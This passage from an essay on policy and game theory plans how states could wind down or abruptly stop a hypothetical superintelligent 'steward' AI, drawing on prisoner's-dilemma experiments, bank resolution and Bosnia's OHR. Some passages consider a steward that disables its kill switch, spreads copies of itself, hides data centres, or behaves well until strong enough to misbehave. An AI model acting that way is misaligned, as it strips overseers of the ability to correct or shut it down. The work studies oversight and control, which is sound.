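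There are serious arguments against this plan. The steward would keep its most coercive power for eleven years after the states voted to end its mandate, and small states that wanted to govern themselves might feel cheated. Governments might also lose interest once the services were back in human hands. The agency would cost money and its inspectors would annoy every army, while the steward did the same work without complaint, so each year governments would have a good excuse to leave things as they were. The agency might also never find out whether it could manage alone, because it would always have a superintelligence behind it.

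The states could avoid some of this by handing over suppression in parts. The agency could fully take over counting chips at declared data centres in year four, since this is fairly ordinary inspection work. It could take over the search for hidden sites later, and the power to close a site by force last. This seems better than handing everything over at the beginning or the end, because the agency would carry real responsibility early while the steward still did the work where failure would be most dangerous.

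### Unravelling before a known end date

If the blocs know the day the steward will stop, their cooperation may collapse long before then. Game theorists call this *unravelling* and derive it by *backward induction*, working out the last decision first and then reasoning back to the present.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had pairs of students repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each pair played eight rounds. In each round, both students got 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, that student got 63 and the other got 22.

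In round eight, defecting earns more whatever the partner does (63 points rather than 51 if the partner cooperates, 39 rather than 22 if the partner defects), and the partner has no later round in which to retaliate. Both players therefore expect defection in round eight. Cooperation in round seven cannot be rewarded, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two perfectly calculating players defect from the start and earn 312 points each, although they could have earned 408 by cooperating throughout.

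For the blocs, the rounds would be the steward's last years in office, and defecting would mean secretly preparing for a race. The reasoning works only if the final choice is a prisoner's dilemma. If the blocs fear losing control of a superintelligence enough to be in a stag hunt, a known end date need not undermine cooperation. The steward would stop a forbidden training run as firmly in its last year as in its first, so cooperation would break down in areas the ban doesn't cover. Blocs might hoard electrical equipment, hire engineers or underfund the agency. The blocs' situation is worse than the game in one respect, because each round of the game starts level, while preparation accumulates. A bloc that begins a year early still has its lead when the ban ends.

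Real players do not defect from the start. Students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment played 20 or 30 games and were randomly re-paired for each one. Each game lasted four or eight rounds and used either the payoffs above ("easy") or harsher ones ("difficult"), in which a lone defector got 87 points and the partner got 5.

| Game | Trust needed to start cooperating | Cooperation in round one, games 1–15 and 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 1–15 and 16–30 |
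|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7%, 88.2% | 9.0%, 3.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0%, 45.2% | 10.4%, 3.8% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3%, 57.1% | 7.9%, 4.0% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1%, 19.5% | 4.1%, 3.2% |

The trust column follows from a formula that Embrey and colleagues use to compare two plans, defecting in every round and cooperating until somebody defects. In the easy eight-round game, a player whose partner follows the cooperative plan earns 408 points by doing the same, 72 more than the 336 from always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, the cooperative plan earns 17 points less than always defecting. Cooperating is therefore the better plan if the player thinks the partner is at least 17/89, or 19 percent, likely to be cooperative. The two games that required the same trust had similar cooperation in round one, although one was twice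 as long as the other.

Over time the students learned to cooperate early and defect late. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, cooperation usually collapsed one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues also modelled how each student learned and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game stayed above 80 percent, while cooperation in the other three games quickly fell below 10 percent. Unravelling can therefore be very slow when cooperation is worth a lot and the end is far away.

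The blocs would dissolve the steward only once, so they might behave more like beginners than like students playing their thirtieth game. But governments have advisers who know the theory, and they would have twelve years to think about it. The experiment's clearest warning is about the final round, where almost everyone ended up defecting in all four games.

### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

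*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) directly compares games with a known end to games with an uncertain one. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, everyone knew the fixed number of rounds. In the others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was one half or three quarters, so these games would last two or four rounds on average, the same as the fixed games. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game, and Dal Bó concentrated on the fourth game onwards, when players understood the rules.

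In the four-round comparison, 46.2 percent of players cooperated in round one when the end was random and 34.6 percent when it was fixed. In round four, the last round of the fixed game, 34.6 percent cooperated under the random end and 10.6 percent under the fixed one. People who played only one round with each partner cooperated about 9 or 10 percent of the time, so players in a known last round behaved almost the same as players in a single-round game. With an average of two rounds, first-round cooperation was 30.9 percent under a random end and 13.3 percent under a fixed one.

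But a random end did not make most people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that even experienced players often fail to cooperate when cooperation could sustain itself. Cooperation also depends on the payoffs. When there was an even chance of another round, both players cooperated in 18.8 percent of Dal Bó's rounds if the payoffs made lasting cooperation a stable outcome, but in only 3.2 percent if they did not. So a random end would help the blocs only if they already valued the ban.

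### Choosing the day

With a fixed date, governments can budget for the handover, the agency knows when its staff must be ready, and no bloc can keep the steward in office by finding fault with the successor. But the steward would have to leave on that date even if the successor didn't work, and the experiments suggest that cooperation would be weakest just before it.

If the steward instead stops once certain conditions hold, the states can wait for the successor, and nobody knows the date years in advance. Even slight uncertainty about the date might help the states cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, shows that cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from everyone knowing the number of rounds. But the uncertainty shrinks as the conditions are met, because everyone can see when only one remains. A bloc that likes the steward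 can also try to prevent one of the conditions from being met.

A random end date makes it hard for a bloc to time its preparations for a race. Suppose preparing takes three months and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of noticing each month. A bloc that knows the date starts three months before it and has a 51 percent chance of being ready and undetected on the day. If a monthly draw instead gives the steward a one-in-twelve chance of stopping, the bloc has to get ready and then stay ready for an unknown time. Its chance of being ready and undetected when the steward stops is about 13 percent, whether it starts preparing at the first draw or three months earlier.

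The blocs could make the draw themselves. Each seals a whole number from 0 to 11 in an envelope, and officials open all three together and add up the numbers. If the total divides exactly by 12, the steward stops that day. As long as one bloc picks its number at random and keeps it secret, the other two cannot bias the result.

The timetable lets the random draws start only once its conditions are met, so chance decides only the exact day the steward ends. Without those conditions, the end could come before anyone is ready, which would be reckless for a power grid. Public servants would find a random ending strange, and a bloc could still begin a race the day after. But by then the agency should only need to catch a project that starts from nothing, which is the ability the earlier tests measured.

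### How regulators plan the end of a bank

Banking has some of the most developed plans for closing an institution that others depend on. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, has described how it closes ordinary banks and how it might have closed the investment bank Lehman Brothers (FDIC, 2011). For an ordinary bank, planning usually starts 90 to 100 days before closure. The agency studies the bank's books, invites buyers to examine them in confidence, and sells the bank as it closes, so most depositors notice very little.

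Lehman had no such plan in September 2008. Its executives began work on an "orderly" wind-down only in the final days. They estimated it would take six months and assumed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York would help. On 14 September, the New York Fed refused to lend without a buyer, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning.

The damage from Lehman's bankruptcy spread through connections that few people had prepared for. The Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion fund that savers treated almost like cash, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, and its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. Investors took about $310 billion out of American money market funds that week. Lehman's trading partners cancelled their contracts, which the bankruptcy gave them the right to do. In its early 2011 plan, Lehman expected its senior unsecured creditors to recover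 only 21.4 percent of what it owed them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave regulators new tools for such a failure. The largest financial companies must write a *living will*, a plan for their own rapid closure that shows which legal entity runs which business and which computer systems the entities share. Regulators can impose stricter rules on a company with an implausible plan and eventually make it sell businesses. If the company fails, the FDIC can move its essential operations into a *bridge company*, a temporary firm owned by the agency that keeps most of the old staff. Trading partners cannot cancel contracts merely because the original company has failed, and the Treasury can lend money to keep the bridge company running.

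The FDIC argues that with these powers it would have been inside Lehman from March 2008 and could have given the directors until July to sell the company or raise capital. The directors might then have accepted a lower price. In August, when Lehman's shares traded at $17.50, a Korean bank reportedly suggested paying $6.40 a share. Directors who still hoped for a government rescue had little reason to consider such a price.

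A steward's living will would be the inventory of its services and their dependencies. Its bridge company would be a temporary operator, owned jointly by the states, that would run the grids and keep the steward's control software working until local companies could take over. The charter could also keep treaties and supply contracts in force when the steward stops, so that nobody can use its dissolution as an excuse to cancel them. The states would need to set aside money for the wind-down in advance, because Lehman's plan depended on a lender that had never agreed to pay.

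The FDIC also considers whether visible preparation could itself cause panic. If inspectors arrive at a bank only when it is in trouble, their arrival may start a run, so the agency keeps staff there permanently. The steward's suspensions should likewise be routine and begin long before anyone wants to end its mandate, so that a one-day suspension doesn't prompt the blocs to start racing. Preparing for an end also doesn't make it inevitable. Between 1995 and 2007, the FDIC prepared to close 150 banks, and only 56 failed.

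This evidence is limited because the FDIC was describing in hindsight what it would have done with powers it had just received, and it had an interest in showing that they would work. Governments also do not always follow such plans. Switzerland had prepared a plan for closing Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. Most importantly, a failing bank has a government above it with money, courts and police, while the three blocs would have nobody above them to take charge of a failed handover.

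### An office that has not closed

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the end of an international supervisor's mandate depends on conditions. The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. At a 1997 conference in Bonn, the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that guides the work, supported broad powers for the post. High Representatives have used these "Bonn powers" to impose laws, dismiss well over a hundred officials and choose the national flag after Bosnian politicians failed to agree on one.

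The council first planned to close the Office of the High Representative in June 2007 and then moved the date to June 2008. In February 2008 it replaced the date with the "5+2" agenda. The five objectives were to settle who owns state property, settle who owns military property, complete the arrangements for the disputed district of Brčko, make public finances sustainable and entrench the rule of law. The two conditions were an association agreement with the European Union, which Bosnia signed that June, and the council's judgement that the country fully complied with the peace agreement.

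Nearly nineteen years later, the Office is still open. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reports that in late 2026 Crishock, an American diplomat, was acting High Representative until the council agreed on a replacement. He was still calling for progress on the 5+2 agenda, and state property remained unsettled. According to RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026), the Office's seventieth report to the United Nations found no progress on the conditions and warned that Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, could gradually separate in practice.

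Few people defend the delay as ideal. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reports that EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas said the EU, like the United States, wanted the Office closed. Republika Srpska's government wants it closed too. In *Влада Српске*, a report by the local broadcaster ATV, the government argues that the conditions for closure will never be met, because Bosniak parties see the Office as an ally and will block progress on them to keep it.

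That account is partisan, and the Office blames Republika Srpska's leaders for obstructing the state. But the incentives are a problem whoever is right. Before the Office can close, politicians who disagree about whether it should close must agree on property. Those who want it to stay lose nothing by waiting, and their opponents would have to concede on property first. Similarly, a bloc that benefits from the steward could fail a test on purpose to keep it in place.

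The conditions may instead be working. If Bosnia's institutions are too weak to survive without the Office, then keeping it open is the right result, and no one can know what would have happened if it had closed in 2008. The more useful lesson is to consider who controls the outcome of each test. An agency can find decoy sites through its own efforts, but it can inspect a sensitive site only if the host bloc lets inspectors in. A bloc that refuses should lose something, such as access to new chips, and the wind-down should continue elsewhere.

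Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports a proposal by Christopher Geidt, a British peer, for a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline. A deadline would end the waiting, but it could reward anyone who obstructed the task until time ran out. The steward's timetable is meant to avoid both problems by requiring a vote within six months if the last test fails. The states could repeat a stage, accept a weaker successor or keep the steward, but they would have to choose openly.

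Another of Bosnia's disputes would probably recur when the steward shuts down. Republika Srpska also wants the laws that High Representatives imposed annulled. If the steward's charter doesn't say which of its rules survive, each bloc may declare the inconvenient ones void the day the steward stops, starting with the ban on rival AIs. The states should therefore pass the ban as their own law before the final switch-off.

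The comparison with Bosnia's Office of the High Representative holds only in part. High Representatives supervise one small country on behalf of outside powers that could withdraw their support, while the steward's supervisors live under its rule. Dissolving the steward too soon could also let someone gain a decisive advantage over the world, a risk that closing the Office does not carry.

### How a wind-down fails

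*Hidden preparation* is the most dangerous failure, and it can look like ordinary business. Signs include a bloc that builds far more electricity supply than its industry needs, moves chips into fortified buildings, or hires retired AI engineers for vaguely described jobs. A halt in publication can also be a sign. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. The agency should therefore track what researchers stop publishing as well as what they publish.

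When *conditions are never met*, the warning signs appear in the reviews. The same test stays open year after year, the explanations barely change, and the party that could settle the question benefits from leaving it open. One failure may mean only that the agency needs more time. If the agency fails the same test three times while passing the others, the states should ask whether the test measures the successor's ability or somebody's willingness to let the steward go.

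The states can recognise a successor that exists only on paper by counting how often the steward still has to correct its work. If that number isn't falling by the end of the fourth year, the agency isn't learning, even if it reports progress. Another sign is that it has never found anything embarrassing to a bloc. If it has carried out thirty inspections of small states and none of a bloc's military data centres, that would suggest it has no real authority over the strongest members.

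The last danger is a crisis between stages, while responsibility is moving from one body to another. If a new disease spreads in year six, when half the world's health ministries have taken over outbreak surveillance and the rest still rely on the steward, each side may assume that the other has traced the first cases. A drill beforehand would reveal this confusion if officials took hours to establish who could order a quarantine. In a real crisis, governments would be tempted to give the steward back all its responsibilities. The charter could instead let it resume a single service for 90 days, require a vote for any extension, and forbid states to begin a new stage in the meantime.

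A timetable is safest if the states can stop after any stage and stay there for years. Lehman's managers had almost no time to carry out a plan that needed six months. If the steward itself becomes the danger, the states won't have twelve years to wind it down, so each stage should leave them better able to manage if they had to do without it the next day.

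## Stopping the steward at once

The twelve-year timetable relies on the steward at almost every stage, from listing the chips to taking back services that local staff can't run. States that have come to fear the steward have the most need to dissolve it, but they can't count on this help. A steward that wanted to stay could leave a data centre off the list, and it would have twelve years' notice.

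Lawmakers have already faced a smaller version of this conflict between speed and order. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model promptly and completely. Developers would also have had to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the bill left them to weigh that risk against the need for a prompt shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

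A steward that makes mistakes but reports them honestly could still help to wind itself down, perhaps on a shorter timetable. At the other extreme, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that a superintelligence might foresee an attempt to switch it off, disable its own kill switch and spread copies of itself across the internet. The preparations described below probably wouldn't stop such a steward. They are for the cases in between, such as a steward that is malfunctioning or that one bloc has tampered with.

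They would also help if the steward stopped without anyone deciding that it should. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the top objective of shutting itself down, with useful work as a secondary objective if it can't. One risk it raises is that people could depend on such an AI for a long time before it manages to shut itself down. A software fault or a cyberattack could stop a steward just as suddenly.

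### When a sudden stop is safer

Suppose that an abrupt switch-off has a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, mostly through a renewed race, and that a ten-year wind-down has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at its end, plus a chance *r* in each of the ten years that the steward itself causes one. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.90 with the switch-off and (1 − *r*)^10 × 0.98 with the wind-down.

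The wind-down and the immediate switch-off are equally risky when *r* is about 0.85 percent a year, and above that the switch-off is safer. If *r* is 0.5 percent, the wind-down has a total risk of 6.8 percent and is the better choice. If *r* is 2 percent, its total risk is about 20 percent, twice that of switching the steward off today. The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly risk above which an abrupt stop is safer |
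|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.85% |
| Abrupt stop carries a 5% risk | 0.31% |
| Abrupt stop carries a 20% risk | 2.0% |
| Abrupt stop carries a 50% risk | 6.5% |
| End of the wind-down carries an 8% risk | 0.22% |
| Wind-down takes five years | 1.7% |
| Catastrophes after dissolution are half as bad as those the steward causes | 0.41% |

The last row matters because some catastrophes are worse than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates disasters that people can recover from, however terrible, from the permanent loss of human life, of civilisation or of any real say over the future. People could recover from blackouts and even a short war, but not from a steward that made itself impossible to remove. But a bloc that won a renewed race might also rule permanently, so it is unclear how much less weight to give the risk of switching the steward off.

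The states choose how long the wind-down takes, and they would learn something about the risk at its end from tests of the successor. Nobody can estimate the other two inputs with any confidence. The risk of an abrupt stop depends on breakout time, on how many services fail and on how much the blocs fear one another at the time. Historical cases of sudden removal show whether wars broke out or regimes survived, but they give no usable figure for a race to superintelligence.

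The steward's own yearly risk is even harder to judge. In the invented case, it has governed for thirty years without a catastrophe. A steward with a yearly risk of 0.85 percent would have a 77 percent chance of the same record, and one with a yearly risk of 10 percent would have a 4 percent chance. The record therefore makes a very dangerous steward unlikely, but the states need to distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, and they can't do that from the record. It is even weaker evidence if the steward is behaving well only until it is strong enough to misbehave.

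The states may find it easier to estimate the chance that the steward is corrupted. Suppose a sound steward has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and a corrupted one has a yearly risk of 10 percent. With the other inputs as in the starting case, an abrupt stop is safer once the states think there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the steward is corrupted. A credible report of tampering could be enough to raise their estimate above this low threshold, and a bloc that wanted a race could forge such a report.

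The states could also choose a plan between these two, preparing for one year and then switching the steward off. If the preparation cuts the risk of an abrupt stop from 10 percent to 6 percent, waiting lowers the total risk as long as the steward's risk that year is below about 4.3 percent. If the steward's risk is 2 percent, the total is about 8 percent, compared with 10 percent for stopping today. Finishing the preparation before any alarm is better still, because the states then don't have to wait.

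### Whether anyone would ever use the right to dissolve

The table has an uncomfortable implication. The worse the states expect a sudden stop to be, the more dangerous a steward they should put up with. If an abrupt stop carries a 50 percent risk, the threshold is nearly eight times as high as in the starting case. This suggests an argument that the steward would become entrenched even though its charter allows the states to dismiss it:

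1. The states will vote to dissolve the steward only if they expect to be better off without it.
2. Each year that the steward does a job, people become less able to do it themselves, so they have more to fear from a power vacuum.
3. Eventually the vacuum looks worse than almost any steward.
4. The right to dissolve the steward stays in the charter, but nobody uses it.

Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?* describes an old version of the second step. He wrote that guardians first prevent their charges from taking a single step alone, and then show them how dangerous it would be to try. Kant's guardians did this deliberately, but a well-meaning steward could have the same effect through a series of sensible decisions. For example, a ministry might ask the steward whether to keep a control room that nobody has used for ten years. If the steward truthfully answers that the money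 would save more lives in a hospital and the ministry closes the room, the country can no longer run its grid alone.

Competition also makes people more dependent on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how organisations that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do, until people can't separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse. Suppliers may disappear too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining supply chains that people need to survive. In the invented case, a firm that makes hand-operated grid equipment would have had almost no customers for decades.

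The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Selections from Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), granted for the sake of argument that a despot could have "superhuman mental activity" and govern well. He still objected that few people would prepare for public duties they had no chance of being allowed to perform. His objection applies better to a steward that replaced governments than to the one in the invented case, where ministers and judges have kept their jobs. But it does apply to suppression, which no human has practised for thirty years.

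Public opinion could entrench the steward further. The steward would probably be the best forecaster of what would happen without it, so voters would have to rely on an interested party whose predictions they couldn't check. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also suggests that some people may one day see switching off an AI as something like murder. They would oppose dissolution even if everyone agreed that the successor was ready.

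The second step in the argument is the weakest, because people lose abilities only if they stop using them. If the states fear a vacuum, they have a reason to maintain successors from the start. The charter could require the steward to return a service whenever a yearly drill showed that local staff could no longer run it. A useful standard from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, since a nominal right to withdraw it may be worthless.

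Both philosophers also accepted temporary rule under certain conditions. Kant allowed a provisional order for a short, definite period if citizens could freely criticize it in print. Mill excused a temporary dictator only if he used all his power to remove whatever kept the people from governing themselves. By Mill's standard, a steward would have to spend its term making itself unnecessary, and closing the control room would be a failure even if it saved money.

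Kant thought that the danger of walking alone was small and that people would learn after a few falls. That is reasonable for electricity or hospitals, but not for suppression, where a single mistake could be permanent.

Another objection to keeping successors ready is that they are possible rivals. A standby AI that could replace the steward is the kind of machine the steward exists to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that redundancy can keep services running through a shutdown, but that additional instances of a dangerous system make it harder to stop. An inspectorate that knew where every chip was could sell that information or help one bloc seize power.

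The objection is strong against a standby AI but weak against fallback staff and human inspectors. Hospital staff who can work without the steward threaten nobody, and inspectors could compete with the steward for its office but couldn't build a superintelligence. The states could therefore keep both at all times and do without the standby AI. That would leave a vacuum only in suppression, and its size would depend mostly on breakout time.

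### Preparing to stop without the steward's help

A steward that monitors the world's data centres would notice a secret plan to stop it, so the preparations can't depend on surprise. The states would do best to begin preparing in the steward's first year, when doing so implies no accusation. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks operators to document in advance their plans for temporary, permanent and partial shutdowns, including who carries each one out and how people will make up for the lost service. It also asks operators to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm from leaving the system on.

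Services run by the steward need manual fallbacks. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) notes that emergency shutdowns are common in nuclear power, finance and lifts, but that fully shutting down an AI model is likely to hurt its users more than targeted restrictions would. The Fukushima accident in 2011 shows why fallbacks matter. The running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel still gave off heat and melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

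*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a human fallback counts only if its staff are competent to work without the AI and practise often enough to stay so. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", even if it is listed in the official register. Maintaining a real one is expensive, because keeping four people in a control room day and night takes about twenty staff, once holidays and training are included, and in most years they would only practise. The AI must also be physically disconnected during drills, because a helpful steward might quietly correct the crew's mistakes.

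Even good crews would provide only a reduced service, perhaps enough for water, hospitals and refrigerated food. If their backup software runs in the steward's data centres, or if the steward wrote it, the fallback could fail when the steward stops. Manual fallbacks also would not prevent a renewed AI race.

Under sealed custody, guards from all three blocs would live at every site that can run the steward, with power switches that no software can override. On the agreed signal, they would cut the power and seal the buildings. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres.

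If the steward runs at 400 sites and the team at each one independently has a 99 percent chance of cutting the power in time, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 2 percent. With 40 sites, it is 67 percent. A charter that confined the steward to a few dozen buildings would make a complete stop much more likely, but an accident or attack at one of them would interrupt more services.

Taking custody of a steward's hardware would not stop copies running elsewhere. If a steward had spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. The last resorts they list for further research are cutting off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and widespread cyberattacks. Any of these could cause much of the damage that the fallback crews were there to prevent. The host state's army could also remove the guards, as it could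 under any joint custody.

A pre-agreed freeze on training would take effect the moment the steward stops, without a negotiation or a vote. The simplest version switches off every large cluster of AI chips until inspectors have checked it. Barnett and colleagues also describe a milder version that would spare hospitals by permitting verified work, but it requires someone to tell permitted work from forbidden training. They rate data-centre monitoring as technically ready, while controls built into the chips had no working prototypes in 2025. Thirty years of stewardship might have produced such controls, but people who distrusted the steward could hardly trust controls it had designed.

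A freeze on training alone wouldn't stop a bloc with a stolen copy of the steward, which could run the copy without training anything. The states would also have to restrict *inference*, the running of finished models. Even then, the freeze couldn't be enforced on undeclared chips, and it wouldn't stop researchers from finding better training methods on paper. Pressure on the blocs to lift it would grow as the cost of idle computers mounted.

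Human verification teams would check that the blocs obeyed the freeze and that the steward had stopped. They would need their own register of chips, their own satellite images and staff who had learned the work without the steward. Barnett and colleagues also rate regular inspections of data centres as technically ready, but these could be too slow. If each visit took two days, a hundred teams would need twelve days to visit 600 sites, and in the worst breakout example a forbidden run would finish in the same time. The teams would therefore need resident inspectors at the largest sites and live readings of electricity use at the others.

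Confirming that no copy of the steward is still running would be harder. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing network addresses and using tools that detect AI-written text, but they warn that tracking down a rogue AI could be effectively impossible. Unexplained electricity use or payments might reveal a copy. If a copy did nothing for a year, the teams would probably not find it.

Somebody also has to be able to give the order. The open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* include who should control an off switch, when they should use it, and how to protect it from hackers and from a misaligned AI. In the invented case, if any one bloc could give the order, it could stop the steward on the day its own secret project was ready. If all three had to agree, a bloc that had tampered with the steward could keep it running. Requiring two of the three to agree would avoid both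 problems unless two blocs conspired. They would have less to gain from conspiring if the same order also started the freeze and sent in the inspectors.
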